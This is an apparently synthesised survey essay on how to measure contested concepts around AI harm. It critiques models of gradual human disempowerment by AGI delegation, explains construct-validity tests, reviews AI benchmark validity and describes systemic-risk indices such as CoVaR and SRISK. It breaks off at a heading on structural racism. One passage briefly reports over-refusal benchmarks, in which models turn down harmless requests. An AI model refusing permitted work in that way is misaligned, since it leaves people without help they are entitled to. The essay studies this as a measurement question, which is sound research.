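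Researchers have quantified structural violence. Galtung and Tord Høivik proposed in 1971 that it could be measured in lost years of life. In *An Empirical Table of Structural Violence* (1976), Gernot Köhler and Norman Alcock estimated that it caused between 14 and 18 million deaths a year, depending on the method, far more than war did. One method used Sweden's life expectancy as the level that other countries could have reached.

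The number of deaths attributed to structural violence depends on the life expectancy used as the benchmark for what was achievable. In a simplified calculation for a population of constant size, annual deaths roughly equal the population divided by life expectancy. A country of 10 million people with a life expectancy of 50 therefore has about 200,000 deaths a year. If 75 was achievable, there would have been about 133,000, so structural violence accounts for the other 67,000. If only 70 was achievable, it accounts for about 57,000.

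Structural violence could be measured despite the metaphor in its name, but the result shows a gap in life expectancy without showing what produced it. A corrupt government, an unfair trade system and a difficult climate could all lower life expectancy by the same amount. The term survives mainly in anthropology and public health, where the physician Paul Farmer used it to link his patients' illnesses to poverty and history. Demographers still count avoidable deaths, but usually without calling them violence. An index of lost human influence could also fall out of wide use if it recorded a decline without showing how much of it AI had caused.

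### Equations that only go down

Writing a scenario as equations forces its author to name variables and say how they affect each other, but it does not make the result a measurement. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) offers a detailed example. "Policy myopia" is the tendency to deal with visible crises and neglect less visible structural risks. Sahoo argues that institutions with this tendency will hand more decisions to AGI because human deliberation looks slow and expensive. People then lose the expertise they would need to challenge those decisions, so institutions delegate even more.

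The central equation, with one symbol simplified, is:

C(t+1) = C(t) × [1 − δD(t) − αU(t)]

C is the human capacity to contest and change AGI recommendations. D is the share of decisions about resources that institutions make without human deliberation. U is 1 if the capacity goes unused that year and 0 otherwise. Sahoo sets δ at 0.08 and α at 0.09, so full delegation reduces capacity by 8 per cent a year and disuse reduces it by another 9 per cent. When D and U are both 1, capacity falls by 17 per cent a year, and about 3.5 per cent of it is left after 18 years.

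Nothing in the equation can raise capacity. It stays level if institutions delegate nothing and keep using their expertise, and otherwise it falls. Sahoo describes a threshold, reached after 15 to 20 years, beyond which recovery becomes infeasible, but in this equation capacity can't recover before the threshold either.

If training and recruitment restored 20 per cent of capacity each year, capacity would rise by 3 per cent a year even with full delegation and disuse. If they restored 10 per cent, it would fall by 7 per cent a year. The outcome depends on the rate of rebuilding, which the equation leaves out. Sahoo argues that institutions won't pay for rebuilding because it competes for money with AI systems and crisis response. That is a reason to expect a low rate, but researchers would have to measure it. One of the paper's graphs shows capacity recovering under the most ambitious reforms,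 but the equation as printed cannot produce a recovery.

Sahoo also tested δ between 0.03 and 0.15 and α between 0.02 and 0.15. Every scenario reached the threshold, after 8 to 50 years, and Sahoo concludes that the threshold is not an artefact of the chosen numbers. But all the tested values are positive, so they change only the speed of the decline. A more informative test would have added a term for rebuilding and measured how large it must be to stop the decline.

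The 8 and 9 per cent rates come from research on quite different losses, including the knowledge manufacturers lose when they outsource, the expertise the British prison service lost through privatisation, and the fading of individual skills. Sahoo gives little reason to think a legislature's ability to question an AGI system would fade at a similar rate.

The time units are also inconsistent. Sahoo cites cognitive skill losses of 5 to 20 per cent a month and converts them to an annual rate of about 8 to 12 per cent. But a loss of 10 per cent a month compounds to about 72 per cent a year, and Sahoo later equates the monthly figures to 60 to 95 per cent a year. The title of one source for the monthly rates, *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory*, also seems at odds with its use as evidence that skills decay over months.

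Sahoo's historical test uses the US federal budget. Inflation-adjusted spending on prevention, which includes long-term planning and preparedness, fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024. Sahoo describes this as a fall from about 86 to 52 per cent of all federal spending, which can't be right because the federal government spent well over $2 trillion in 2007. The percentages fit a total of about $175 billion much better, which may be prevention and crisis spending combined. Even with that correction, the test shows money moving between categories over a period when no AGI was allocating the budget. This fits the claim that governments neglect prevention after a crisis, but it isn't evidence about whether AI makes people less able to govern.

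Sahoo's list of observable signs is more useful. It includes how long policy experts stay in prevention work and how often people challenge AGI recommendations. Sahoo interprets a fall in challenges as lost capacity, but also warns that a formal system for challenges can give a false impression of human control if almost none of them succeed. Both few challenges and many unsuccessful ones would then support the theory. To test it properly, researchers could plant known errors in AI recommendations and record how often officials find them and get them corrected. If officials who had relied on AI for years did as well as those who hadn't, that would be evidence against the theory.

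Other models also assume the direction of change. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) adapts a result from ecology, in which extra food for prey can destabilise both predator and prey populations. In the adapted model, AI capability is the food supply, human capability is the prey, and delegation to AI is the predator. The ecological populations rise and fall in cycles, but the collapse of human capability is permanent because the model treats zero capability as a state that nobody can leave. People can relearn skills from books, recordings or one another, so this assumption needs evidence.

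Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026), in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, allow AI either to weaken or to strengthen human thinking, leaving the direction an empirical question. *Human-AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse* (2026) assumes more about the direction but makes predictions that could be proved wrong, including that people who depend more on AI will write with a less varied vocabulary, and that conditions will suddenly get worse beyond some critical level of dependence. The vocabulary prediction is easier to test, because if no sudden change appears, a defender of the critical level can always say that society hasn't reached it yet, unless the model fixes that level in advance.

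### Indicators borrowed from ecology

*The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) derives three indicators of AI risk from established models of populations and ecosystems, and presents them as illustrations of a method. This has an advantage over inventing an index from scratch, because a mathematical model determines how its quantities are related and which way an indicator should move.

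The difficulty is in deciding what the ecological terms stand for. A basic model of population growth is:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

N is the size of the population, r is its growth rate when it is small, and K is the largest population that the environment can support. For fish, N is the number of fish, but for AI it might be the number of running copies of a model, the number of companies that use it, or the share of tasks it performs. If a company replaces an old model with a new one, an analyst could count that as a death, a birth or neither, and each choice gives a different growth rate. K is even harder to determine, because the limit on AI use depends partly on laws and business decisions that people can change.

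Ecology may be more helpful with Kasirzadeh's idea of resilience. Kasirzadeh cites work by the ecologist Marten Scheffer and colleagues, who found that many systems that change abruptly at a threshold recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach it. Suppose half of a disturbance remains after one month. If the system becomes less resilient and 90 per cent remains after a month, the disturbance takes between six and seven months to halve. With random shocks of the same size, the variance of the system's fluctuations also rises about fourfold.

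Researchers could check whether electricity grids or payment systems take longer to recover from small faults as they come to rely more on AI. Steady or shorter recovery times would count against the accumulative hypothesis for those systems. Longer times would support it only weakly, since old equipment could also slow recovery. The method also needs long records from a system whose basic workings stay the same, and AI may change those workings too quickly. It would not give warning of a shock large enough to bring down a healthy system.

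### From image to testable claim

A metaphor can support measurement once researchers restate it as a claim with named variables, a direction of effect, a time scale, and an observation that would count against it. For example, they could restate the boiling frog metaphor as a claim about how the speed at which employers automate jobs affects resistance, measured by strikes, protests and votes for restrictions. The claim would be that when two regions lose the same share of jobs to automation, people resist less in the region where it takes ten years than in the one where it takes two. If researchers compared many such regions and found just as much resistance in the slower ones, the claim would be wrong.

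The time scale matters because without one, people can always say that a failed prediction will come true later. It also determines what researchers should compare. A strike might follow layoffs within weeks, whereas a political party that opposes automation could take a decade to form. Researchers who ended a study after two years might wrongly conclude that there was no resistance because it was slow to develop.

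The main link in Kulveit and colleagues' argument can take a similar form. One version is that when a state raises less of its revenue from taxes on work, its policies follow public opinion less closely over the next 20 years. Rentier states allow a partial test before AI has replaced many workers. Norway has earned large revenues from oil since the 1970s and remains a democracy, which counts against the idea that depending less on taxes from work is always enough to have this effect. But Norway already had strong democratic institutions when the oil money arrived, and most Norwegians still work and pay tax. A defender of the hypothesis could reasonably exempt states with either feature, but would have to do so before looking at the next case.

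## How is an indicator of a contested concept tested?

After researchers restate a vague idea as a claim about named variables, they still have to show that their numbers measure those variables. They could check a tape measure against a more accurate instrument, but no such instrument exists for exclusion or loss of influence, so they have to build a case from indirect evidence. Psychologists developed many of the methods for doing this while trying to measure traits such as intelligence.

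### From psychology to AI

Between 1950 and 1954, a committee of the American Psychological Association worked out what psychologists should investigate before they publish a test. A familiar method was to choose an outcome psychologists wanted to predict, such as job performance, and check whether test scores correlated with it. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) dealt with the harder case of a quality that no single outcome defines.

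Their answer was the "nomological network", a set of theoretical claims about how a concept relates to other concepts and to things people can observe. A theory of lost influence might predict that officials who have lost influence overturn fewer decisions, and that an office can use a lot of AI without its staff losing influence. Each prediction rules out some measures. Dell and Rambachan (2026), in *The Measurement Revolution?*, point out that no single prediction can show that a measure is right, and that a prediction may fail because the theory is wrong, even if the measure is fine. This ambiguity is hard to avoid with contested concepts, because people who disagree about the concept often disagree about the theory too.

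Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists follow this advice on quantifying construct validity, and that the validity of many popular measures is therefore unknown.

Jacobs and Wallach (2019) brought these ideas to computer science in *Measurement and Fairness*. They argued that many unfair results from automated systems come from a mismatch between a concept, such as a patient's need for care, and the quantity the software actually uses. To expose such mismatches, they combined tests from political science, education and psychology into one set covering reliability and seven aspects of validity. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) applied the seven aspects to generative AI in *Position* and combined them with Adcock and Collier's four levels. A team can then use each test to question its definition of the concept as well as its scoring procedure. Their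 running example is a measure of how much text an AI system produces that demeans social groups.

### Coverage and reliability

Researchers test an indicator's coverage, or content validity, by checking whether it includes what belongs to the concept and leaves out what doesn't. They need an explicit definition of the concept, and people who know the subject well enough to criticise it. Suppose a team counts phrases that compare a social group to animals or diseases. In Wallach and colleagues' example, people with disabilities might object that the count misses another demeaning habit, calling them "inspirational".

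An indicator can also fail by including things that aren't part of the concept. Jacobs and Wallach discuss software that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. It used the future cost of a patient's care as a measure of need, but cost also depends on how easily the patient can get care. An indicator can have the right parts and still combine them badly. In an index that adds up its parts, for instance, a good score on one can hide a very poor score on another.

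Many people start by asking whether an indicator's scores look plausible, which psychologists call face validity. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (2022) treats absurd scores as a reason to reject a measure, but plausible scores as very weak evidence that it is valid.

Reliability is the degree to which a measure gives the same result when the thing it measures has not changed. Testing it requires measuring the same cases at least twice. Jacobs and Wallach describe Tim Clifford, a respected New York teacher with over 26 years' experience. A statistical model based on changes in his pupils' test results gave him 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. It is hard to believe that his teaching had changed that much. A similar change in a measure of influence would be harder to interpret, because a new AI system could really change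 who makes decisions within a year. Researchers would do better to repeat that measurement after a few weeks.

Low reliability also distorts the tests that follow. If the errors are random, the correlation between two measures of the same thing is about the square root of the product of their reliabilities. Two such measures with a reliability of 0.5 each would correlate at only √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that they measure different things. High reliability does not guarantee validity, however. A count of arrests may be perfectly repeatable and still miss every crime that led to no arrest.

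### Agreement and separation

Convergent validity is agreement with other measures of the same concept. The comparison is most informative when the other measure is already validated and uses a different method. Sarah Wysocki, another teacher in Jacobs and Wallach's account, received a low score from a statistical model although her principal, her colleagues and her pupils' parents all thought highly of her. Agreement can be misleading when measures share a flaw. Two tools that predict reoffending from arrest records, for example, will probably agree because both treat arrests as if they were crimes.

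An indicator has discriminant validity if it measures the intended concept distinctly from other concepts. Researchers test this by also measuring a concept that might be confused with the intended one and checking how strongly the two sets of scores correlate. Psychologists have struggled to show discriminant validity for tests of social intelligence, because scores on those tests correlate highly with scores for mental alertness. Some correlation is acceptable, but it should be no higher than theory predicts.

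One table can show agreement and separation together if researchers measure at least two concepts by at least two methods. Psychologists have used this design, the multitrait-multimethod matrix, since 1959. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher studies 200 public agencies where AI recommends decisions, and takes four measurements at each:

- **Adoption, by survey.** Staff estimate the share of their work that they do with AI.
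- **Adoption, by logs.** Computer records show the share of cases in which staff used the AI system.
- **Loss of influence, by survey.** Staff report how often they tried to change a decision they disagreed with and could not.
- **Loss of influence, by logs.** Records show the share of staff objections to AI recommendations that left the decision unchanged.

The correlations across the 200 agencies might look like this:

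| | Adoption (survey) | Adoption (logs) | Loss of influence (survey) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption (logs) | 0.70 | | |
| Loss of influence (survey) | 0.35 | 0.20 | |
| Loss of influence (logs) | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.62 |

The two measures of lost influence correlate at 0.62, although one relies on people's opinions and the other on computer records. They pass the test because this correlation is higher than both the 0.20 between measures that share neither concept nor method and the 0.35 between measures that share only a method. The difference between 0.20 and 0.35 is an effect of the method itself. In the surveys, it may arise because some people agree with almost any statement.

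Suppose the researcher had chosen easier measures of lost influence. The researcher asks staff in the survey how much AI shapes decisions at their agency, and uses the logs to calculate the share of all decisions that the AI system produced and nobody edited. Both measures tend to rise when an agency uses more AI, whether or not its staff could still change a decision.

| | Adoption (survey) | Adoption (logs) | Loss of influence (survey) |
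|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption (logs) | 0.70 | | |
| Loss of influence (survey) | 0.75 | 0.64 | |
| Loss of influence (logs) | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.62 |

In the second table, the two "influence" measures still correlate at 0.62, so anyone who checked only for agreement would accept them. But each correlates even more strongly with both measures of adoption. When the two adoption scores are held constant, the influence measures correlate at about 0.65 in the first table but only 0.14 in the second, so adoption accounts for nearly everything the second pair have in common.

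A defender of the second pair could reply that adoption causes people to lose influence, so the correlations ought to be high. The correlations in the table cannot rule this out, and if it is true, holding adoption constant would remove part of the real effect. The researcher needs cases of high adoption without loss of influence, and could look for agencies that use AI in almost every case but where staff objections regularly succeed. If those agencies still score high on "loss of influence", the measure is tracking adoption. Wallach and colleagues suggest a similar test for their measure of demeaning text, using outputs that are hostile but do not demean any social group.

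### The same test on real benchmarks

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, checked whether benchmarks that claim to measure the same concept rank language models in a similar order. A benchmark is a set of test questions with a rule for scoring the answers. The researchers ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and dropped eight of the benchmarks because of problems with the scores.

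Benchmarks of safety concepts such as bias often disagreed with one another. Benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge agreed well, but about as well across the two concepts as within each, so they did not distinguish reasoning from knowledge. In a comparison of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, a shared scoring format predicted similar rankings better than a shared concept did, especially when a language model graded the answers.

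BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, is a real counterpart to the second table. In one question, the model is told that Maria and John often go to the gym together and is asked who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might an unbiased model that reasons badly. Model rankings on BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with those on other bias benchmarks, with a difference in average correlation of 0.15 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). BBQ accuracy is often the only bias score that companies report when they release a model.

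Some benchmarks have distinguished between related concepts as intended. Tests of refusal could not detect excessive caution, so researchers created tests of "over-refusal", in which a model turns down harmless requests. Models that scored well on the refusal tests tended to score badly on the over-refusal tests.

These results should be interpreted cautiously because capable models do well on most tests, and Desai and colleagues did not control for this general ability. General ability may be why reasoning and knowledge look so alike. Wealth could have the same effect in a study of countries, since rich countries might score high on many measures that have little else in common.

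An indicator can be useful even when its parts correlate weakly. The Apgar score, for example, rates a newborn's condition by adding up five signs, which need not correlate for the total to be useful. A composite index of harm may likewise combine job losses with false news reports. Its designers then can't cite high correlation between the parts as evidence of validity, so they have to defend the choice of parts and weights directly.

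### Prediction, stability and consequences

Researchers test an indicator's predictive validity by checking whether its scores predict an outcome they did not use to build it. In the health example, Black and white patients with the same predicted costs were not equally healthy, so the scores were a poor guide to who needed care. A measure of lost influence might predict how long an agency takes to correct a known error in its AI system. If it did not, the researcher would need to determine whether the measure was flawed or whether staff influence matters less for correcting errors than the theory implies.

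A score should also mean the same thing in different groups. Testing this requires enough cases from each group and some independent check on them. Jacobs and Wallach cite a study of dating websites which found that both men and women overstate their height, but men do so more often and by more. Averaging thousands of these reports would reduce random error, but the difference between the sexes would still be distorted. Similarly, staff in a strictly hierarchical agency may be reluctant to say in a survey that nobody listens to them, which would make the agency look better than it is.

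The meaning of a score can also change over time. In the agency example, the adoption logs record when staff use the AI system. If a supplier later builds AI into the software that staff use for every case, they may stop opening a separate tool, and measured adoption will fall while real adoption rises. Wallach and colleagues say researchers should test validity again whenever they use an instrument in a new context. Desai and colleagues checked for changes over time by separately analysing models released before and after October 2024, and their main findings held for both groups.

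The last test, consequential validity, examines what happens when people use the scores. Researchers have to observe the measure in use and talk to the people it affects. If a company used a measure of demeaning text to block such text, it might also block advice to members of the demeaned groups who want to write about their own lives. Using a measure can also make it less accurate. If a government rewarded agencies for low scores on lost influence, managers could accept trivial objections from staff and reject serious ones, and the score would improve without anyone gaining influence.

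### How often researchers do this

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) looked at how far the designers of language-model benchmarks follow such advice. They searched the titles and abstracts of 46,114 papers from six leading conferences for language-model benchmarks, which left 2,189 papers. A language model reduced these to 522, and 29 expert reviewers then kept 445 and answered 21 questions about each.

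Of the 445 papers, 78.2 per cent defined what their benchmark measured, but the reviewers judged 47.8 per cent of those definitions to be contested. So about 41 per cent of all the benchmarks had a widely agreed definition. Just over half the papers (53.4 per cent) gave some evidence of construct validity, and 35.2 per cent compared the benchmark with others on similar subjects. Only 16 per cent used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing results.

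These percentages are approximate, because two reviewers who coded the same 46 papers agreed only moderately (average kappa 0.52). The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without publishing at a conference. "Some evidence" is a low bar, since it includes papers that only argued that their tasks were realistic. Thorough validation will be harder for measures of harm to a whole society, because researchers have fewer cases and can't rerun them the way they can rerun a benchmark on another model.

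All 12 people whom Harvey and colleagues interviewed about representational harm had rejected at least one published measure, and no more than one or two of them used any given measure. One found that many examples in a dataset for detecting gender bias merely contained words about gender. Several had found mislabelled entries in public datasets. Half were uncomfortable using any public benchmark, because the answers may have been in a model's training data.

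The interviewees usually asked first whether a measure was valid and whether it suited their own product. They worried about reliability in principle, but most did not consider it when choosing a measure. Harvey and colleagues suspect that the published measures had already failed on other grounds before reliability came up. Many interviewees built their own tests from private company data instead. These tests may suit the product better, but outsiders cannot easily check them or compare their scores with anyone else's.

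### Can AI help to write the definitions?

All of these tests are easier with an explicit definition, so Agarwal and colleagues tested whether AI could produce a useful first draft of one. They tried it on hate-based rhetoric and digital empathy (the empathy that people perceive in a chatbot). Each draft had to break the concept into patterns with gaps to fill, such as "a text that expresses [kind of hatred] towards [kind of group]", and define every option for each gap.

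Researchers used OpenAI's o3 model to define each concept in two ways. In the direct approach, they requested the whole definition in a single prompt. In the other, several AI agents reviewed the literature, simulated a discussion among experts, and then wrote and criticised successive drafts. The researchers also rewrote an existing definition from a published paper in the same format. One human expert per concept then spent about 15 hours scoring all three versions from 1 to 5.

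The multi-agent process did not reliably produce better definitions than the direct one. For hate-based rhetoric, both AI drafts scored 1 for clarity, 2 for ease of turning into a measurement and 3 for detail, while the published definition scored 1 on all three. For digital empathy, the direct draft scored 4 for clarity and the multi-agent draft scored 1. The main advantage of the multi-agent process was that people could inspect its records of how it reached a definition.

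The most common problem with the AI drafts was inconsistency. One draft defined a target group by a list of protected characteristics, but its options left out some of them and added migration status, which was not in the definition. Anyone who used those options to label text would not be measuring the concept as defined. The published definitions were also at a disadvantage because they were not written for this format.

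Agarwal and colleagues then labelled the same texts under each definition and calculated how well the labels from one could predict the labels from another:

recoverability = 1 − (prediction error ÷ original uncertainty)

A score of 1 means that one set of labels perfectly predicts the other, and 0 means that it doesn't help predict the other at all. Scores ranged from about a third to a half for hate-based rhetoric, and from about an eighth to a third for digital empathy. Different definitions of the same concept therefore led to quite different distinctions, which a researcher who picked one definition without looking at the others could easily miss.

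The study was small, and both experts were co-authors of the paper, although they had no part in producing the drafts. It also did not test whether people label text more accurately with an AI-drafted definition. At most, it supports using AI to write a first draft that people then correct. Simulated experts cannot replace the people a measure affects, who may have objections that did not appear in any simulation.

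### Values and power

None of these tests can settle a dispute about values, such as what counts as exclusion in hiring. Jacobs and Wallach accept this for fairness, and argue that many technical disputes about which formula measures fairness are disputes about what fairness is. They want people to argue about those values openly instead of hiding them in mathematics, where the people most affected will find them harder to challenge.

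Dell and Rambachan's partial reply is that having many possible measures does not make measurement subjective if researchers check each one against a clearly stated aim. Suppose one group defines loss of influence as officials being unable to change decisions, and another as citizens being unable to change them. A researcher can measure both at the same 200 agencies. If the same agencies score worst on both measures, an inspector with time to visit only a few can choose those without resolving the dispute. If the rankings differ, people still have to decide whose influence matters more, but they will know which agencies the decision affects.

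AI makes it easy to produce dozens of versions of an indicator, so a researcher may be tempted to report only the one that supports the conclusion they prefer. Choosing the measure before seeing the results, or reporting all the serious alternatives, would make this selective reporting harder.

The reply also assumes that the rival definitions are considered. In *The Benchmark Trap*, Branford and Kraft (2026) argue that the choice of what to evaluate reflects power and reinforces it. Laboratories that top a well-known benchmark gain prestige, trust and money, so other developers build systems to compete on the same test. As competing becomes more expensive, the rewards go increasingly to rich companies. Branford and Kraft draw on the philosopher Iris Marion Young, who used "structural injustice" for harm that can come from normal practices each participant could defend. They think benchmarking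 fits this description and may harm smaller laboratories, researchers outside the dominant institutions, and groups of users neglected in the tests.

Some of Branford and Kraft's evidence is fairly strong. An earlier study co-written by Kraft examined 20 question-answering benchmarks. It found that several had too many questions about men and Western places, and that the popular ones came mostly from elite Western institutions. Branford and Kraft also describe FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems that OpenAI paid the research organisation Epoch AI to create. OpenAI and Epoch AI kept the funding secret until OpenAI announced a model that did well on the problems, and they had only a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on them.

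Branford and Kraft go too far when they conclude from Bean and colleagues' review that many benchmarks are "largely useless". The review recorded whether papers offered evidence of validity, and a benchmark may be valid without such evidence. Bean and colleagues examined GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, and judged it a generally valid test of school mathematics despite several weaknesses. Branford and Kraft also concede that widespread deliberate misconduct is hard to prove, though their argument about structure doesn't depend on it.

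Wallach and colleagues separate definitions from scoring procedures, which could reduce the imbalance because people who can't read code can still say what a definition of demeaning text leaves out. But if these people are only consulted, a company can listen to every objection and keep its original definition. Agencies and their software suppliers also have power because they own the records a researcher would need to fill in the log columns of the correlation table. An agency that expected to score badly would have a good reason to refuse access.

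## Have other fields made such concepts measurable?

Economists have built many indicators of systemic risk in finance, and public-health researchers have done the same for structural racism. Both groups had independent outcomes to compare their indicators with: recessions and bank rescues for economists, and differences in illness and death between places for public-health researchers.

### CoVaR and SRISK

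Economists took up the idea of systemic risk after the Great Depression, when failures of local banks set off failures across the financial system. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2025) traces the idea's history and gives one of the most cited definitions, in which Kaufman and Scott describe it as the risk that an entire system breaks down. When the financial system breaks down, banks stop lending for everyday business, and companies and workers suffer. The definition therefore links systemic risk to outcomes that economists can observe, such as lost output and lost jobs.

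Banks usually measure their own risk as "value at risk". A bank's weekly value at risk at the 99 per cent level is the loss it should exceed in only one week out of 100. Two banks can have the same value at risk even if one could fail without harming anyone else and the other's failure would bankrupt half its lenders.

To capture that difference, Adrian and Brunnermeier (2016), in *CoVaR*, applied value at risk to the whole financial system and asked how it changes with the condition of one bank. Their main measure is:

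ΔCoVaR = system's value at risk when the bank is in distress − system's value at risk when the bank is in its median state

A bank is in "distress" when its loss equals its own value at risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in a bank's typical week the system loses more than 4 per cent of its value only one time in 100. When the bank is in distress, the loss exceeded one time in 100 is 10 per cent. The bank's ΔCoVaR is the difference, 6 percentage points.

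Adrian and Brunnermeier estimated ΔCoVaR from the weekly share returns of 1,823 US financial companies between 1971 and 2013. They used quantile regression, which fits a line to a chosen percentile of the system's losses instead of to the average. If the line has a slope of 0.5, and a bank loses 12 per cent in distress and nothing in a typical week, ΔCoVaR is 0.5 × 12, or 6 percentage points.

ΔCoVaR measures how much the financial system's risk rises when a firm is in distress, while the reverse measure looks at the firm's own risk during a crisis. A venture capital firm will probably do badly in a financial crisis, so its reverse measure is high. Its ΔCoVaR is low because it often has bad weeks for reasons of its own, so its distress reveals little about the system.

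ΔCoVaR also gives high scores to small companies that hold similar investments. If a large bank split into ten identical small ones, each would have the same ΔCoVaR as the original, because they would all get into trouble together. This is useful for finding shared weaknesses, but a high score doesn't mean that a bank causes trouble for others. Falling house prices, for example, might hurt the bank and the system at the same time. Adrian and Brunnermeier accept this and describe ΔCoVaR as a statistical measure of how losses move together, not of what causes them. They also advise regulators against using it as an explicit target or to set taxes, since each bank's score depends on the risks that other banks take.

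Timing is another problem, because banks tend to take more risk when markets are calm, so a measure that uses only current prices can show low risk just as danger builds up. Adrian and Brunnermeier therefore made a forward-looking version from features such as a bank's size and its debt relative to its equity. Its value at the end of 2006 would have predicted more than a third of the ΔCoVaR that followed in the 2007–09 crisis. This result is helpful to anyone who already trusts ΔCoVaR, but it is weak evidence that ΔCoVaR measures systemic risk, because the outcome in the test was ΔCoVaR itself.

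SRISK starts from a bank's accounts. Brownlees and Engle (2017), in *SRISK*, define it as the capital a bank would be expected to lack in a crisis, which they take to be a fall of more than 10 per cent in the stock market within a month:

SRISK = k × debt − (1 − k) × equity × (1 − expected equity loss)

Here k is the share of its assets that a bank should hold as capital, which Brownlees and Engle set at 8 per cent. Equity is the market value of the bank's shares. Take a bank with debt of 90 and equity of 10, whose shares would be expected to lose half their value in a crisis:

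SRISK = 0.08 × 90 − 0.92 × 10 × 0.5 = 7.2 − 4.6 = 2.6

Before the crisis the bank has assets of 100 and needs capital of 8, so its equity of 10 is enough. In the crisis its equity falls to 5 and its assets to 95. It now needs 7.6 and is 2.6 short. A bank with debt of 80 and equity of 20 would have a surplus of 2.8 after losing the same percentage of its equity, so under the formula a bank's shortfall rises with its borrowing as well as with its sensitivity to the market.

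To get a figure for the whole system, Brownlees and Engle add up the shortfalls and ignore the surpluses, because a healthy bank's spare capital is unlikely to reach a failing one during a crisis. The total is roughly what a government would have to pay to rescue the system.

Brownlees and Engle tested SRISK against outcomes that are not part of its formula. Banks with a higher SRISK before the 2007–09 crisis tended to receive more capital from the US Federal Reserve during it, even after allowing for size. Rises in total SRISK also came before falls in industrial production and rises in unemployment. In early 2005, Lehman Brothers and Bear Stearns were already among the companies with the highest scores. These are better tests than the one for forward-looking ΔCoVaR, but officials decided which banks to support, and they may have been watching the same share prices that go into SRISK. Economists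 also developed many such measures after the crisis, when they knew which banks had failed.

Critics have criticised both the formula and its data. A Federal Reserve (2020) note argues that SRISK is generally too low because it lets a bank's expected shortfall be negative. Suppose the bank in the example is equally likely to lose 10 or 90 per cent of its equity in a crisis. The average loss is still 50 per cent, so SRISK is still 2.6. But the bank would have a surplus of 1.08 in the milder case and a shortfall of 6.28 in the worse one. Counting the surplus as zero gives an expected shortfall of 3.14. Iyengar, Luo and colleagues (2017) object that SRISK relies on stock prices, with little validation against banks' financial statements, and propose a measure based on those statements instead.

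How closely SRISK agrees with regulators' stress tests depends on how the two are compared. Brownlees and Engle cite research in which SRISK ranked US banks much as the stress tests did when the researchers divided regulatory shortfalls by total assets. The rankings differed substantially when they divided by risk-weighted assets. A researcher looking for convergent validity could report either result.

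### Testing 19 measures against the economy

The designers of a measure have some freedom to choose tests that suit it. In *Systemic Risk and the Macroeconomy*, Giglio, Kelly and Pruitt (2015) applied the same test to 19 existing measures, including CoVaR and ΔCoVaR but not SRISK. They argued that a measure meant to guide policy should help to predict harm to the real economy, so they used industrial production as their main outcome.

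They first removed the part of each change in production that was predictable from its own past, leaving the surprises. They then tested whether each measure improved forecasts of the 20th percentile of those surprises, which they used to represent a bad quarter. A more extreme percentile would have been closer to the idea of a crisis but would have left too few cases.

Fifteen of the 19 measures had a statistically significant relationship with bad quarters in the US on the data used to fit the forecasts. This test is easy to pass because a flexible enough formula can fit the past by accident. Giglio and colleagues also ran a harder test, in which they made each forecast using only data from before the forecast period. The table gives the percentage improvement over a forecast that used only the historical 20th percentile. A negative number means the measure made the forecast worse, and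 an asterisk marks improvements significant at the 10 per cent level or better.

| | US from 1950 | US from 1976 | US from 1990 | UK from 1990 | EU from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CatFin | 5.7* | 13.3* | 17.8* | 4.9* | 12.1* |
| Volatility of financial shares | 3.2* | 5.6* | 8.1* | 6.1* | 6.9* |
| CoVaR | 1.4 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 6.6* | 4.9* |
| Simple average of all measures | −2.3 | −3.8 | −11.4 | −8.8 | −1.3 |
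| Average weighted by shared movement | −0.8 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 7.7* | 13.1* |
| Average weighted by predictive power | 6.4* | 13.0* | 15.0* | 1.0 | 4.6 |

Only two measures, the volatility of large financial companies' shares and CatFin, were significant in every column. CatFin estimates the financial sector's value at risk from the spread of returns across companies at a single time. Both measures failed when Giglio and colleagues replaced US industrial production with a broader index of economic activity, for which a different measure worked best. They concluded that no single measure was reliable in every version of the test.

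Combining the measures helped only when the researchers chose the weights carefully. Putting all 19 into one regression fitted the US data very well but made forecasts from 1950 onwards 58 per cent worse, because the regression had fitted chance patterns in past data. A simple average never improved the forecasts. The best US index gave more weight to measures that had individually predicted bad quarters, and it improved forecasts by 6 to 15 per cent. CatFin alone did about as well, so the main advantage of the index was that researchers didn't have to know in advance which measure to trust. Giglio and colleagues write that this index was significant in every region, but their table shows this only for the US. In the UK and the EU, the version that weighted measures by how closely they moved together did better.

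The study also contains a good test of discriminant validity, in this case whether volatile share prices predict recessions only because investors everywhere are nervous. In this separate US test, the volatility of financial companies' shares improved forecasts by 5.2 per cent, while the volatility of other companies' shares made them 0.7 per cent worse. The indicator was therefore measuring something particular to finance.

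False alarms are harder to interpret. Many of the measures rose sharply when no crisis followed. The measures may have been noisy, or the authorities may have prevented a crisis. Giglio and colleagues found that rises in three of their indicators predicted large cuts in US interest rates, which suggests that the central bank was reacting to the danger. If such cuts always prevented a crisis, none would follow even when an indicator had measured the risk correctly.

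Forecasting bad outcomes instead of average ones has since become common. *Capturing Macroeconomic Tail Risks* describes rapidly growing research on large falls in economic output, most of which uses quantile regression. Finance therefore has a shared kind of test more than a shared indicator.

### Structural racism in public health

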